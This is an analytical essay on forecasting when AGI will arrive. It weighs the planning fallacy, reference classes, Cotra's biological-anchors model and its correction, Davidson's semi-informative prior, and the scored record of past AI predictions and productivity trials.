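Eighteen months is a short time, and the misses within it are not independent. If AI progress sped up in 2024, that one change would have made forecasts of test scores, revenue and mathematics too low, so Todd's long list of misses may amount to little more than a single surprise. A slightly different period can also suggest the opposite lesson. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the odds that AI would soon automate AI research because unusually fast progress in 2025, which had seemed quite plausible, didn't happen.

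However, the record of late forecasts goes back further than Todd's 18 months. According to Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, superforecasters in 2021 predicted AI scores for June 2022 on two benchmarks. They expected 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, but the best AI scored 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, they expected 57% and it scored 68%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also underestimated AI, superforecasters most of all. But nearly all of this evidence concerns language models. Progress in language and programming came sooner than researchers predicted in the 2016 survey, while progress in games and robotics came later.

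Benchmarks are also the easiest kind of progress to measure, and some contain very few problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. A new model reached that score within a few weeks by solving just five of the set's 15 problems. A reader pointed out that the previous best models had solved one each and together had solved three.

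Problems with known answers are also easier than real research. Mathematicians have posed a separate set of 49 open problems under the FrontierMath name. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026 ten of them had been solved, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI. That is about 20%, compared with 94% on the ordinary benchmark, but it is still remarkable because these problems had defeated mathematicians, and one of the ten counted as a breakthrough. Skeptics also can't easily say that mathematics was never the real test. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have named AI solving Millennium problems as a sign that it was time to panic.

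The case is weakest for the economy. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, has observed that AI is becoming more impressive as fast as people with early dates predict, but more useful only as fast as people with late dates predict. Customers are paying far more for AI than almost anyone expected, which counts against this, but an industry can grow several times over and remain a small part of the economy. The forecasters' success is also weak evidence, because predicting little economic change over 18 months is safe in most years. So the record gives no reason to move dates for economic effects earlier, and it doesn't show that they should move later.

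Past errors may also be a poor guide because forecasters learn from them. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved. If a forecaster has already corrected a bias toward late dates, moving the forecast earlier would make it too early. But Cotra's experience suggests that learning can be slow. She allowed for faster progress in January 2026 and soon thought she had not allowed for enough.

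How much to discount a claim of "AGI in two years" also depends on which group the speaker belongs to. The late forecasts came mostly from people who expected slow or moderate progress, and few listeners were proposing to discount those forecasts. Todd found that what company heads said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. The scenario *AI 2027*, which has some of the earliest detailed dates, was also too early. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measured progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace by July 2026. At that pace, two years of predicted progress takes about two years and eight months. This supports some discount, but a much smaller one than the fourfold delay of Simon and Newell's chess prediction would suggest.

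## The view that the range should widen while the date stays put

Recent AI forecasts by company heads have mostly been too early, while nearly everyone else's have been too late. Someone who hears "AGI in two years" may therefore suspect the date is wrong without knowing whether to move it earlier or later. One response is to keep the date and widen the range around it.

Suppose the speaker gives even odds that AGI will arrive by the end of 2028 and is 90% sure it will arrive between 2027 and 2030. A listener who takes this view still gives even odds for the end of 2028 but widens the 90% range, perhaps into the 2040s. They move the middle date only if they have evidence that such forecasts tend to be too early or tend to be too late.

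### Ranges that can't all be right

We can sometimes tell that forecasters are overconfident before anyone knows the answer. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website about 30 questions. Readers gave probabilities for half of them, which were yes/no questions, and for the other half gave ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On some questions, so many of the ranges failed to overlap that at most half could be right.

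If half the readers predict that AI will score between 30% and 50% on a test in 2027 and the other half predict between 60% and 80%, at least half of them will be wrong whatever the score is. A few clashes like this could still be bad luck. With 15 such questions, a group could split in half on three, be entirely right on the other twelve, and still be right 90% of the time. But a group is very unlikely to get every range right on twelve hard questions, so even a few split questions suggest that the ranges were too narrow.

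We can't tell from the disagreement which half is wrong. A listener who moved every range later would improve some readers' forecasts and make others worse, while widening every range would help both groups. Carlini's volunteers were not professional forecasters, and he planned to remind them of their answers every January from 2026 to 2030.

Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, applied the same lesson to himself. He said he would not be surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years, or if they improved only in ordinary ways, though he thought something in between was more likely than either. He had been confident between about 2018 and 2021 that language models were toys. He also found that none of the limits proposed for them was as firm as a physical law.

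Carlini's case for a slowdown is that trends can end for reasons that don't show up in the trend. NASA received 0.1% of the US federal budget when it was founded in 1958. Its funding grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, and an observer at that point could reasonably have expected a base on the moon. Within five more years its share of the budget had halved, and it never recovered. Carlini believed something would also stop language models from improving exponentially, but admitted he had no idea what.

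Wide ranges should narrow as evidence comes in. Carlini took the disappointing GPT-4.5 model as an early sign that progress might be stalling. The advances of 2026 rule out a plateau that began in early 2025, but one could still begin next year.

### One wrong number in a careful model

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra built the best-known model of AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. It forecast "transformative AI", which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The model works roughly as follows:

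1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI. Nobody knew, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology (the "anchors"), such as the computation a human brain performs.
2. Estimate how fast the computing power available for training will grow.
3. Estimate how fast better algorithms will reduce the computation needed.
4. Find the year in which the available computation meets the requirement.

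The second and third steps together give the growth of "effective compute". The model's middle date was in the 2050s. By early 2026, most people in the debate expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Scott Alexander went back to see what had gone wrong in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

Most of the error came from the third step. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, which would halve the computation needed every 32 months. The estimate from later data is about 200% a year, which would halve it in under eight months. Cotra based her number mainly on one paper, which measured how much computation image-recognition systems needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012. That amount had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate because researchers had been working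 directly on that narrow test, and because transformative AI might need progress on several problems at once.

Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become easy, so few improvements were left to find, while the most advanced systems still had plenty of room to improve. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

A simplified calculation shows how much this one number matters. In the model, effective compute had to grow about a trillionfold (twelve orders of magnitude).

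| Estimates corrected | Computing power, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | ×2.8 | ×1.3 | ×3.6 | 22 |
| Computing power only | ×3.6 | ×1.3 | ×4.7 | 18 |
| Algorithms only | ×2.8 | ×3.0 | ×8.4 | 13 |
| Both | ×3.6 | ×3.0 | ×10.7 | 12 |

Cotra's model was more elaborate than this and gave later dates, but correcting its inputs has a similar effect. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended the model to allow for AI speeding up AI research, which brought the middle date forward to 2043. When the analyst John Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's version, the middle date became 2030.

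Unless progress stalls, the original forecast was decades too late, and the usual correction for the planning fallacy, moving the date later, would have made it worse. *AI 2027* was too early. Both forecasts came with unusually detailed reasoning, but readers could not have told from that detail whether each would prove too early or too late.

The 2020 model's range of dates was also too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as the middle of today's forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, traced this to the model's use of single values for uncertain quantities, such as the rate of algorithmic progress. The model had a very wide range for how much computation AGI would need, but that range didn't account for errors in the rate of algorithmic progress. Allowing that rate to be anywhere from 30% to 200% a year would have spread the dates in the table from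 13 to 22 years away, before considering any other uncertainty.

The model's output also depends heavily on who supplies the inputs. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* kept Cotra's estimate of the computation required but took some of the other inputs from superforecasters. This gave about a 3% chance of meeting the requirement by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100.

Even the corrected date of 2030 should have a wide range. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as computation grows. If so, slower growth in computing power would slow algorithmic progress too, and errors in forecasting the two would compound. Alexander lists this among his reasons for later dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, where he expects a worldwide shortage of computing power in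 about 2028.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the method itself was unsound, not just one number, because averaging several guesses doesn't help if the guesses have nothing to do with the answer. One anchor, for example, was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, most of it in nematode worms. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one barely changes the result. His reply defends the middle date but not the range, because far-fetched possibilities at either end can make a forecast look suitably uncertain without covering the ways it is likely to fail.

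A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure had more or less settled the answer in advance. In that case, a better figure for algorithms would have led to adjustments elsewhere, and the forecast would have stayed in the 2050s. Alexander answered that Cotra had little choice because there was only one usable study of algorithmic progress. The reader pointed out that her 2022 revision, which moved her own date to 2040, made about five changes, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Outsiders can't settle this, but the possibility is another reason to give a model's date less weight than the amount of work behind it suggests.

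### What nobody can check yet

A review published in April 2026 by RAND, a policy research organization, found similar weaknesses across the field. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that nobody can score a forecaster's record on AGI, because AGI hasn't arrived. Independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models, look for coding errors in them or test them with other assumptions. AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know forecasting, but there is no evidence on how much weight to give each. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers revised and checked it.)

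Sarma and colleagues rate the available signals by how consistent and independent they are. They rate growth in computing power and investment "high" and predictions of specific years "low". They advise decision-makers to treat those years as tentative.

The review gives less support to leaving the date alone. It also gives a "high" rating to the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. In Metaculus forecasts, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasters who fully took in new evidence shouldn't keep revising in the same direction, so this long run suggests that they were slow to react. But the run may reflect only a few surprises, because surveys, forecasting sites and models all respond to the same new AI systems. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters' shared social networks can lead to shared errors. Today's dates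 also already include the past revisions, so the next revision could be towards a later date.

### Can a range be too wide to use?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for advanced AI and a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. A government deciding whether to regulate AI this year can't do much with a range of 85 years. The range may also be too narrow at the early end, because it leaves only about a 5% chance that advanced AI arrives before 2035, and many forecasters now expect AGI before then.

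A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* faced this problem in 2015, when he had to estimate the size of the 2025 market for carbon fiber in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than 1,000. He drew a flowchart of how events might unfold and how to respond to each, instead of giving a number.

Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. Governments can start with measures that would be worthwhile whether AGI came in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test AI systems. Other measures make sense only if AGI comes at certain times, so officials should decide in advance what would make them reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. This approach works well for choices that people can revise but helps less with a single large commitment. Preparing too early also has drawbacks,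 such as rules that favor big companies over new ones.

People can also misuse a wide range as an excuse to do nothing. Alexander complains that critics who found faults in Cotra's model concluded they could keep assuming AGI was far away. The faults were real, but they made an early date more likely as well as a late one. For someone confident in 2020 that AGI would come in the 2050s, widening the range would have meant taking the 2030s more seriously.

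### When the direction is known

Widening the range doesn't correct errors that consistently run in the same direction. Wider ranges around the thesis students' predicted dates would still have been centered about three weeks too early. But correcting a bias doesn't make individual forecasts reliable, so a listener may need to both move the date and widen the range.

Arguments about AI timelines can also give reasons to move the date earlier or later. In his 2022 review of Cotra's model, which the wiki page *Bio Anchors* reproduces, Alexander discusses three objections from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Two of them, that biology is a poor guide to AI and that sudden new methods matter more than gradual improvement, mostly added uncertainty. The third was that AGI would come sooner than Cotra thought, because if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers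 would probably find better ones first. Existing methods have improved quickly instead, but Yudkowsky's reason for expecting an earlier date was available before that evidence came in.

A forecaster's record can also show which direction they tend to err in, though rarely clearly. Planned Obsolescence reports that Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she describes another possible underestimate, in addition to her low forecast of AI's time horizon. She had predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After a run of AI proofs she thought she had been wrong, but a closer look made this less clear. Together with the 2020 model, this is some reason to move Cotra's forecasts earlier, but not anyone else's.

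Some forecasters don't need wider ranges. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 90% ranges for when AI would reach various milestones. When Alexander checked in 2023, only one range had failed, because AI had not yet beaten people at the video game Angry Birds. Other ranges may still fail, since many had years left to run, but these researchers were much more cautious than someone who names a single year.

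However much a listener widens the range around "AGI in two years", they still accept a 50% chance of AGI within about two years if they keep the speaker's even odds at the end of 2028. Many people who doubt the claim think that chance is too high, so they disagree with the date as well as the confidence.

The range also has almost no room to widen on the early side. Alexander reserves some probability for dates after 2045 in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". Suppose a listener does the same and gives 20% to those dates, while accepting the speaker's forecast for the remaining 80%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2028 falls from 50% to 40%, so the median moves later, even though the listener only meant to be less certain and did not assume that the speaker made a planner's mistake.

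## Is an AI timeline claim a plan?

The students whose theses ran three weeks late were predicting their own work, but many people who name a date for AGI aren't building it. If these outsiders aren't prone to the planning fallacy, correcting their dates for it will add an error.

### People who do the work and people who watch

Buehler and colleagues tested this in the last of their five studies. They recruited 123 students as observers and assigned three to each of the 41 students in the control group of the computer-tutorial study. Every observer learned the student's age, sex and subject, the deadline, and the date by which the student expected to finish. Some observers also read the plans the student had written down while making that prediction. Others read how long the student had taken over similar assignments, and the rest read both.

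| | Students doing the work | Observers who read the plans | Observers who read the past record | Observers who read both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Average error | 1.3 too early | 1.2 too late | 2.0 too late | 1.9 too late |
| Typical miss, in days | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Students finished by the predicted date | 29% | 66% | 68% | 71% |

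The observers were biased too, but in the other direction. Their predictions averaged 8.5 days, 1.7 days too late. They were no more accurate than the students, and may have been less so. When they wrote down their thoughts, nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past, compared with 2% of the students. The observers were also about four times as likely as the students to mention things that could go wrong. Even the observers who saw only the student's plans predicted a later date than the student did.

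Observers also relied more on the deadline than the students did. When it was two weeks away, observers predicted 11.7 days and students 7.4. When it was one week away, observers predicted 5.1 days and students 3.6. People watching the AI industry have no such deadline, so the dates they predict may vary much more.

Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, looked at why the two groups differ. They asked 98 Canadian students to write a story about filing their tax returns. In some stories everything went well and the student filed on April 2. In others everything went badly and the student filed on April 30, the last day allowed. The researchers told half of the students writing each kind of story to make it likely and the other half to make it unlikely. The students then predicted when they would really file.

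Writing a likely story about delays made no detectable difference to students' predictions. Those who wrote one predicted filing 14 days before the deadline, and those who wrote an unlikely one predicted 16. But writing a likely story in which all went well moved the prediction from 12 days before the deadline to 19. The researchers later reached 54 of the students, who on average had predicted filing 15.5 days before the deadline but filed 12.1 days before it.

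Another 98 students each read one of these stories and predicted when its writer would file. These observers did take delays seriously, predicting that the writer would file 6 days before the deadline if the story went badly and 22 days before if it went well. Their average prediction was close to the truth, but only because two large errors canceled out. Among the pairs with known filing dates, predictions were 9.5 days too early from observers who read a story that went well and 7.3 days too late from those who read one that went badly. The observers had seen the instructions, so they knew the writer had been told which kind of story to produce.

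The head of an AI laboratory who predicts when the company will reach its own goal is in the planner's position, and probably underestimates the possible delays. An outside forecaster is closer to the observer's position, and is more likely to think of delays and may even overestimate them. But a vivid scenario can make an outsider's forecast earlier or later. For example, someone who has just read *AI 2027* may give an early date without having planned anything. Many people fall in between, such as an engineer at one company who is forecasting the whole field.

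The evidence is mixed on whether observers are less prone to the planning fallacy than planners. Roy, Christenfeld and Jones (2014) compared people doing tasks with people watching them, and concluded that the bias comes from how tasks are stored in memory, not from being involved in them. The research review *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) reports that observers have less of an advantage when predicting how many hours a job will take than when predicting when it will be finished. In one study, people with long experience of a voicemail system underestimated the time beginners would need by more than the beginners themselves did.

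Observers do seem better at judging how wrong an estimate could be. In a study that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, software developers were far too sure of their own estimates even though they could look up their past errors. Other developers who saw the same record were much more realistic. This supports widening the range around someone else's date more than it supports moving the date.

### When the bias shrinks or reverses

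Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found no general tendency to underestimate how long work would take across all the tasks they reviewed. People often allow too much time for small jobs, but they tend to underestimate larger ones. Software projects of at least 100 working hours, for example, had a median overrun of about 20%.

Brady, Wolters and Yu (2022), in *Self-regulation of time*, asked 210 college students to time a piece of coursework they expected to finish in one sitting. The students predicted 126 minutes on average and took 124. About 47% took longer than predicted, 32% took less time, and 21% reported matching their prediction exactly. Students who expected the work to be hard allowed more time, relative to what they needed, than those who expected it to be easy. The students were taking a course that taught time management, and they reported their own times, so other people may predict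 less accurately.

The apparent tendency to underestimate larger jobs by more is partly a statistical illusion, so it doesn't show that the bias must be enormous for AGI. Suppose 100 people do the same job, everyone predicts 100 hours, and luck makes half of them take 80 hours and half take 120. If you sort the jobs by how long they took, all the "large" ones ran over and all the "small" ones finished early, although the job was the same. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compared 13 studies. All seven that measured size by the actual time or cost found that people underestimated larger jobs by more. The studies that measured size by the prediction found little or no underestimation of larger jobs. Examples like the Sydney Opera House have the same weakness, because people choose them for having taken so long.

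Some of the effect is real. When experimenters set the size of the job by handing people stacks of paper to count, people underestimated the larger stacks by more. But what counts as large depends on what else people have just seen. In another experiment, people watched a circle on a screen and then held down a key for as long as it had appeared. They held the key too briefly for an 847-millisecond interval when it was the longest in the series, and too long when it was the shortest, so their guesses drifted toward the middle of the range. If AI forecasts followed the same pattern, forecasters would put near milestones too late and distant ones too early, though a comparison between milliseconds and decades is weak evidence.

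Selection also makes estimates for completed projects more likely to be too low than estimates in general. People are more likely to start a job if they underestimate how long it will take, and clients often hire whoever promises to finish soonest. The same selection affects an early AGI date that won a laboratory funding, but not an outside forecaster's date, since nobody started building AGI because of it.

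Power seems to strengthen the bias. Weick and Guinote, in *How Long Will It Take?*, ran four studies with students at the University of Kent:

- They told half of a group of 20 students that their opinions would carry real weight in a university decision. These students' predictions for their next coursework assignment were too early by 2.5 days, compared with 1.4 for the others.
- They had 40 students recall a time when they had power over someone or when someone had power over them, and then format a text. The students who recalled having power predicted 4.0 minutes and took 8.9. The others predicted 6.3 and took 9.1.
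- They asked 64 students to predict how long everyday tasks would take. Recalling power led to shorter predictions, but the difference vanished when students first thought about how long such tasks had taken them before.
- They followed 206 students through a term. The correlation between how powerful students felt in daily life and how far they underestimated their coursework was .21, which is weak.

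In the first two studies, the students with power made errors that were 76% and 77% larger. Samples of 20 and 40 often exaggerate an effect, and a student recalling an old episode is a poor substitute for a chief executive. The students with power in the coursework study also finished parts of their work sooner than the others. A powerful person's predicted date can be less accurate even when the work is finished earlier, which is plausible for a company head who can order more chips and hire more people.

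### Projects, trends and use in the economy

Some AI timeline claims are about scheduled projects, such as opening a data center or releasing a model. In these projects, one company controls most of the steps and has done similar work before. The planning fallacy and reference class forecasting both apply directly to these claims.

Other claims extrapolate a trend in capability to predict, for example, that AI systems will complete month-long software tasks by a certain year, but nobody has scheduled that milestone. The forecast is wrong if the trend speeds up or slows down, or if the measurements are poor, so the date could be too late as well as too early.

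The pace of AI progress is hard to estimate. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. An improvement that would have taken four years at the old pace would take two at double the pace, but anywhere from one year and five months to three years and eight months across that range.

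Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. This is a good reason to widen the range of a forecast based on a trend, but not to treat the forecaster as a planner.

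A third kind of claim is about AI's use in the economy, such as the claim that AI will do half of all office work by 2030. Brooks's history of delays suggests that such a date depends on adoption as well as research. On claims of this kind, researchers have compared what people expected from AI with what they got.

### Expected and actual gains at work

The best-known comparison is METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), whose results Lobentanzer (2026) reports in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterward, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

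Outsiders also overestimated how much time AI would save the developers. Economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts predicted 38%, and both groups were further off than the developers themselves. The observers in the tutorial study had looked for obstacles to somebody else's plan, whereas these experts were judging a technology and apparently didn't allow for the time developers would spend checking and repairing its output.

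Lobentanzer found similar gaps in medicine. Microsoft advertised that DAX, a tool that listens to a doctor's appointment and drafts the notes, saved five minutes per visit. In a trial with 238 physicians, DAX had no statistically significant effect on the time they spent on notes, while a rival tool, Nabla, cut it by 9.5%. The physicians used the tools in only about a third of visits. People can also underestimate how much AI helps. In another trial, freelance programmers who used AI to write a small web server finished 56% faster, but guessed that the gain was 35%. That task was short and required no knowledge of an existing project.

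METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the time a task took by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

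The true savings were probably larger. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

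The developers in the first trial had expected to save 24% of their time, and within about a year the estimated saving for those who came back was 18%. The 18% figure is uncertain, but it suggests that their expectation was more premature than wrong, so a disappointing result with one year's tools is a poor guide to results with the next year's.

METR has since tried comparing AI models with each other, which avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a piece of model-training software. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using Opus 4.6 got in eight.

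An increase in one worker's output doesn't automatically reach customers. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, examined a report that Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, and if the new code is as good as the old, Kwa calculates that each researcher's output at least doubled. Research output need not rise eightfold with code, because coding is only part of research. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) summarizes work by Demirer and colleagues, who found that AI's effect was largest on the number of changes programmers made to their code and smaller on the number of finished releases. More new applications appeared in software marketplaces, but people's total use of applications did not rise.

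So if someone infers a date for AI's effect on the economy from what AI can do, that date is likely to be too early, even if they are right about the capability. The studies do not show how much later it should be, because they measure the size of the gains at one point in time, not how long the full gains take to arrive.

### The reference class problem

As the thesis students and the chess prediction showed, the size of a correction depends on which past cases a listener chooses. Buehler and colleagues write that one reason people fail to use their own experience is that past tasks can seem too different from one another to tell which ones resemble the new one. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. AGI belongs to several classes, since it is a large software project, a subject of past AI predictions, and the possible result of a technology that has improved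 exponentially, as solar panels have.

Take the claim "AGI in two years", made at the end of 2026. Each class gives a different date.

| Reference class | What happened in it | "Two years" becomes | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large software projects | Median overrun of 20% | 2.4 years | Spring 2029 |
| Early AI predictions | The chess prediction took four times as long as Simon and Newell allowed | 8 years | End of 2034 |
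| Recent AI predictions | Progress ran at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* | 2 years 8 months | Summer 2029 |
| Exponential technologies | Progress doubled its pace after the forecaster measured it | 1 year | End of 2027 |

All four calculations are fragile. The software figure measures hours of work, not calendar time, and leaves out abandoned projects. The chess prediction is a single case. The last row applies only if the speaker assumed the old pace. If the speaker had already included the speed-up, the calculation would count it twice.

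A listener who picks the reference class after seeing these dates can justify almost any opinion. It is safer to choose the class based on how the speaker arrived at the claim. A laboratory head's schedule belongs with the software projects, and perhaps with past statements by laboratory heads. A forecast made by extending a graph belongs with other forecasts made that way. Often more than one class will fit, and the gap between the dates they give is a rough minimum for the listener's uncertainty, because it doesn't include the variation within each class.

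### An outside view without a project

In 2021, Tom Davidson, who later extended Cotra's model, proposed an outside view that doesn't treat AGI as a project. He asked what probability someone should give to AGI if they knew only that researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 without success. He called the answer a "semi-informative prior". A prior is the probability a person starts from before considering detailed evidence, and this one is only semi-informative because it ignores how close researchers seem to be.

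Treat each year of research as one attempt. Let 1/*m* be the chance of success that it would have been reasonable to give the first year, and let *n* be the number of years that have failed since. The chance of success in the next year is then

1 / (*m* + *n*)

and the chance of success at some point in the next *k* years is

*k* / (*m* + *n* + *k* − 1).

Each failure lowers the chance a little, because it suggests that the problem is harder. Setting *m* to 2 gives a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the 18th century, but that would have meant a 50% chance of AGI in the first year. Davidson thought a chance of about 1 in 300 was more reasonable, based partly on how often other ambitious research efforts had succeeded.

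By the end of 2026, 70 years had passed without AGI. With a starting chance of 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is 2 / (300 + 70 + 2 − 1), or 2/371, about 0.5%. A starting chance of 1 in 100 gives 1.2%, and 1 in 1,000 gives 0.2%.

This method still has the reference class problem, because the first year's chance comes from comparing AGI with other goals. Counting calendar years is also questionable because far more people and computing power go into AI now than in 1956. In 2021, counting years alone gave about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson's central estimate was about 8%, because he also considered versions in which the number of attempts grows with research effort and computing power.

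The result isn't a forecast either. With *m* at 300, the formula wouldn't reach even odds of AGI for another 369 years, and it would have given the same answer if AI had made no progress since 1956. It does show how strong the speaker's evidence must be. To raise the probability from 0.5% to the speaker's 50%, that evidence must be about 185 times as likely to appear if AGI is less than two years away as if it is not. AI's recent results in mathematics and programming are strong evidence that AGI is closer than the formula implies. But we would expect roughly the same results if AGI were five or ten years away, so they are much weaker evidence that it is less than two years away.

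## The record of long-range technology forecasts

A listener who can't decide whether AGI is a project can look at how past forecasts of new technology turned out. If most of the predicted dates were too early, that would be a reason to move "AGI in two years" later, whatever the speaker's job. Several researchers have scored old forecasts, but their results depend heavily on what they counted as a miss.

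### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a collection that two researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had built by searching the literature back to 1950. Of its 257 predictions about AI, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. People phrase such dates in many ways, so Armstrong turned each one into a single year by these rules:

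- If someone gave a range, he used its midpoint.
- If someone gave a year with even odds, he used that year.
- If a prediction combined several experts' opinions, he used the median expert's date.
- If someone gave a date only for weaker or stronger AI, he used that date unchanged.

Taking midpoints can distort what people meant. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the example of two people who predict AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but taking midpoints could put their dates 50 years apart.

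The dates varied widely, and gaps of 50 years were common. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, with 34 of the 95 predictions. A cynical explanation is that a date about 20 years away is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant but too distant to be proved wrong during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

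Good forecasting could also produce this cluster. If AGI had the same 3.4% chance of arriving every year, the median wait would always be about 20 years, and a well-calibrated forecaster would keep answering "about 20 years" until AGI arrived. Repeating the same answer for decades therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster ignored the evidence.

We can't yet say that the predictions in the collection were too early overall. Their median date is 2030, so about half have yet to come due.

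### A misread spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert, only one for how each person had arrived at a date. One possible entry in that column was "expert authority", which could mean an expert relying on intuition or a non-expert relying on experts. The entry appeared 62 times, exactly the number of experts in the paper.

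As a result, AI researchers who gave reasons for their dates counted as non-experts, while Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist who misquoted Minsky, counted as an expert. Five people, including Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and their publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), added a warning to the paper in 2017.

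Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by what people actually did.

| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| People working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts are no longer similar. People working on AGI gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. This difference doesn't show which group is right.

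AI Impacts, the research group where Grace published the correction, also cleaned up the collection. It removed duplicates, survey averages, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years and some predictions that weren't about general AI, and added a few that Wang and Potter had missed. The median date of the resulting 65 predictions, by Armstrong's rules, was still 2030.

In about half of the comparisons between the cleaned collection and surveys, people who had volunteered a date in public gave earlier dates than similar survey respondents, typically by about a decade. In the other half, the dates were about the same. So when someone chooses to announce a date, it is reasonable to suspect that their colleagues expect a later one. But colleagues can be wrong too, as the researchers surveyed in 2022 were.

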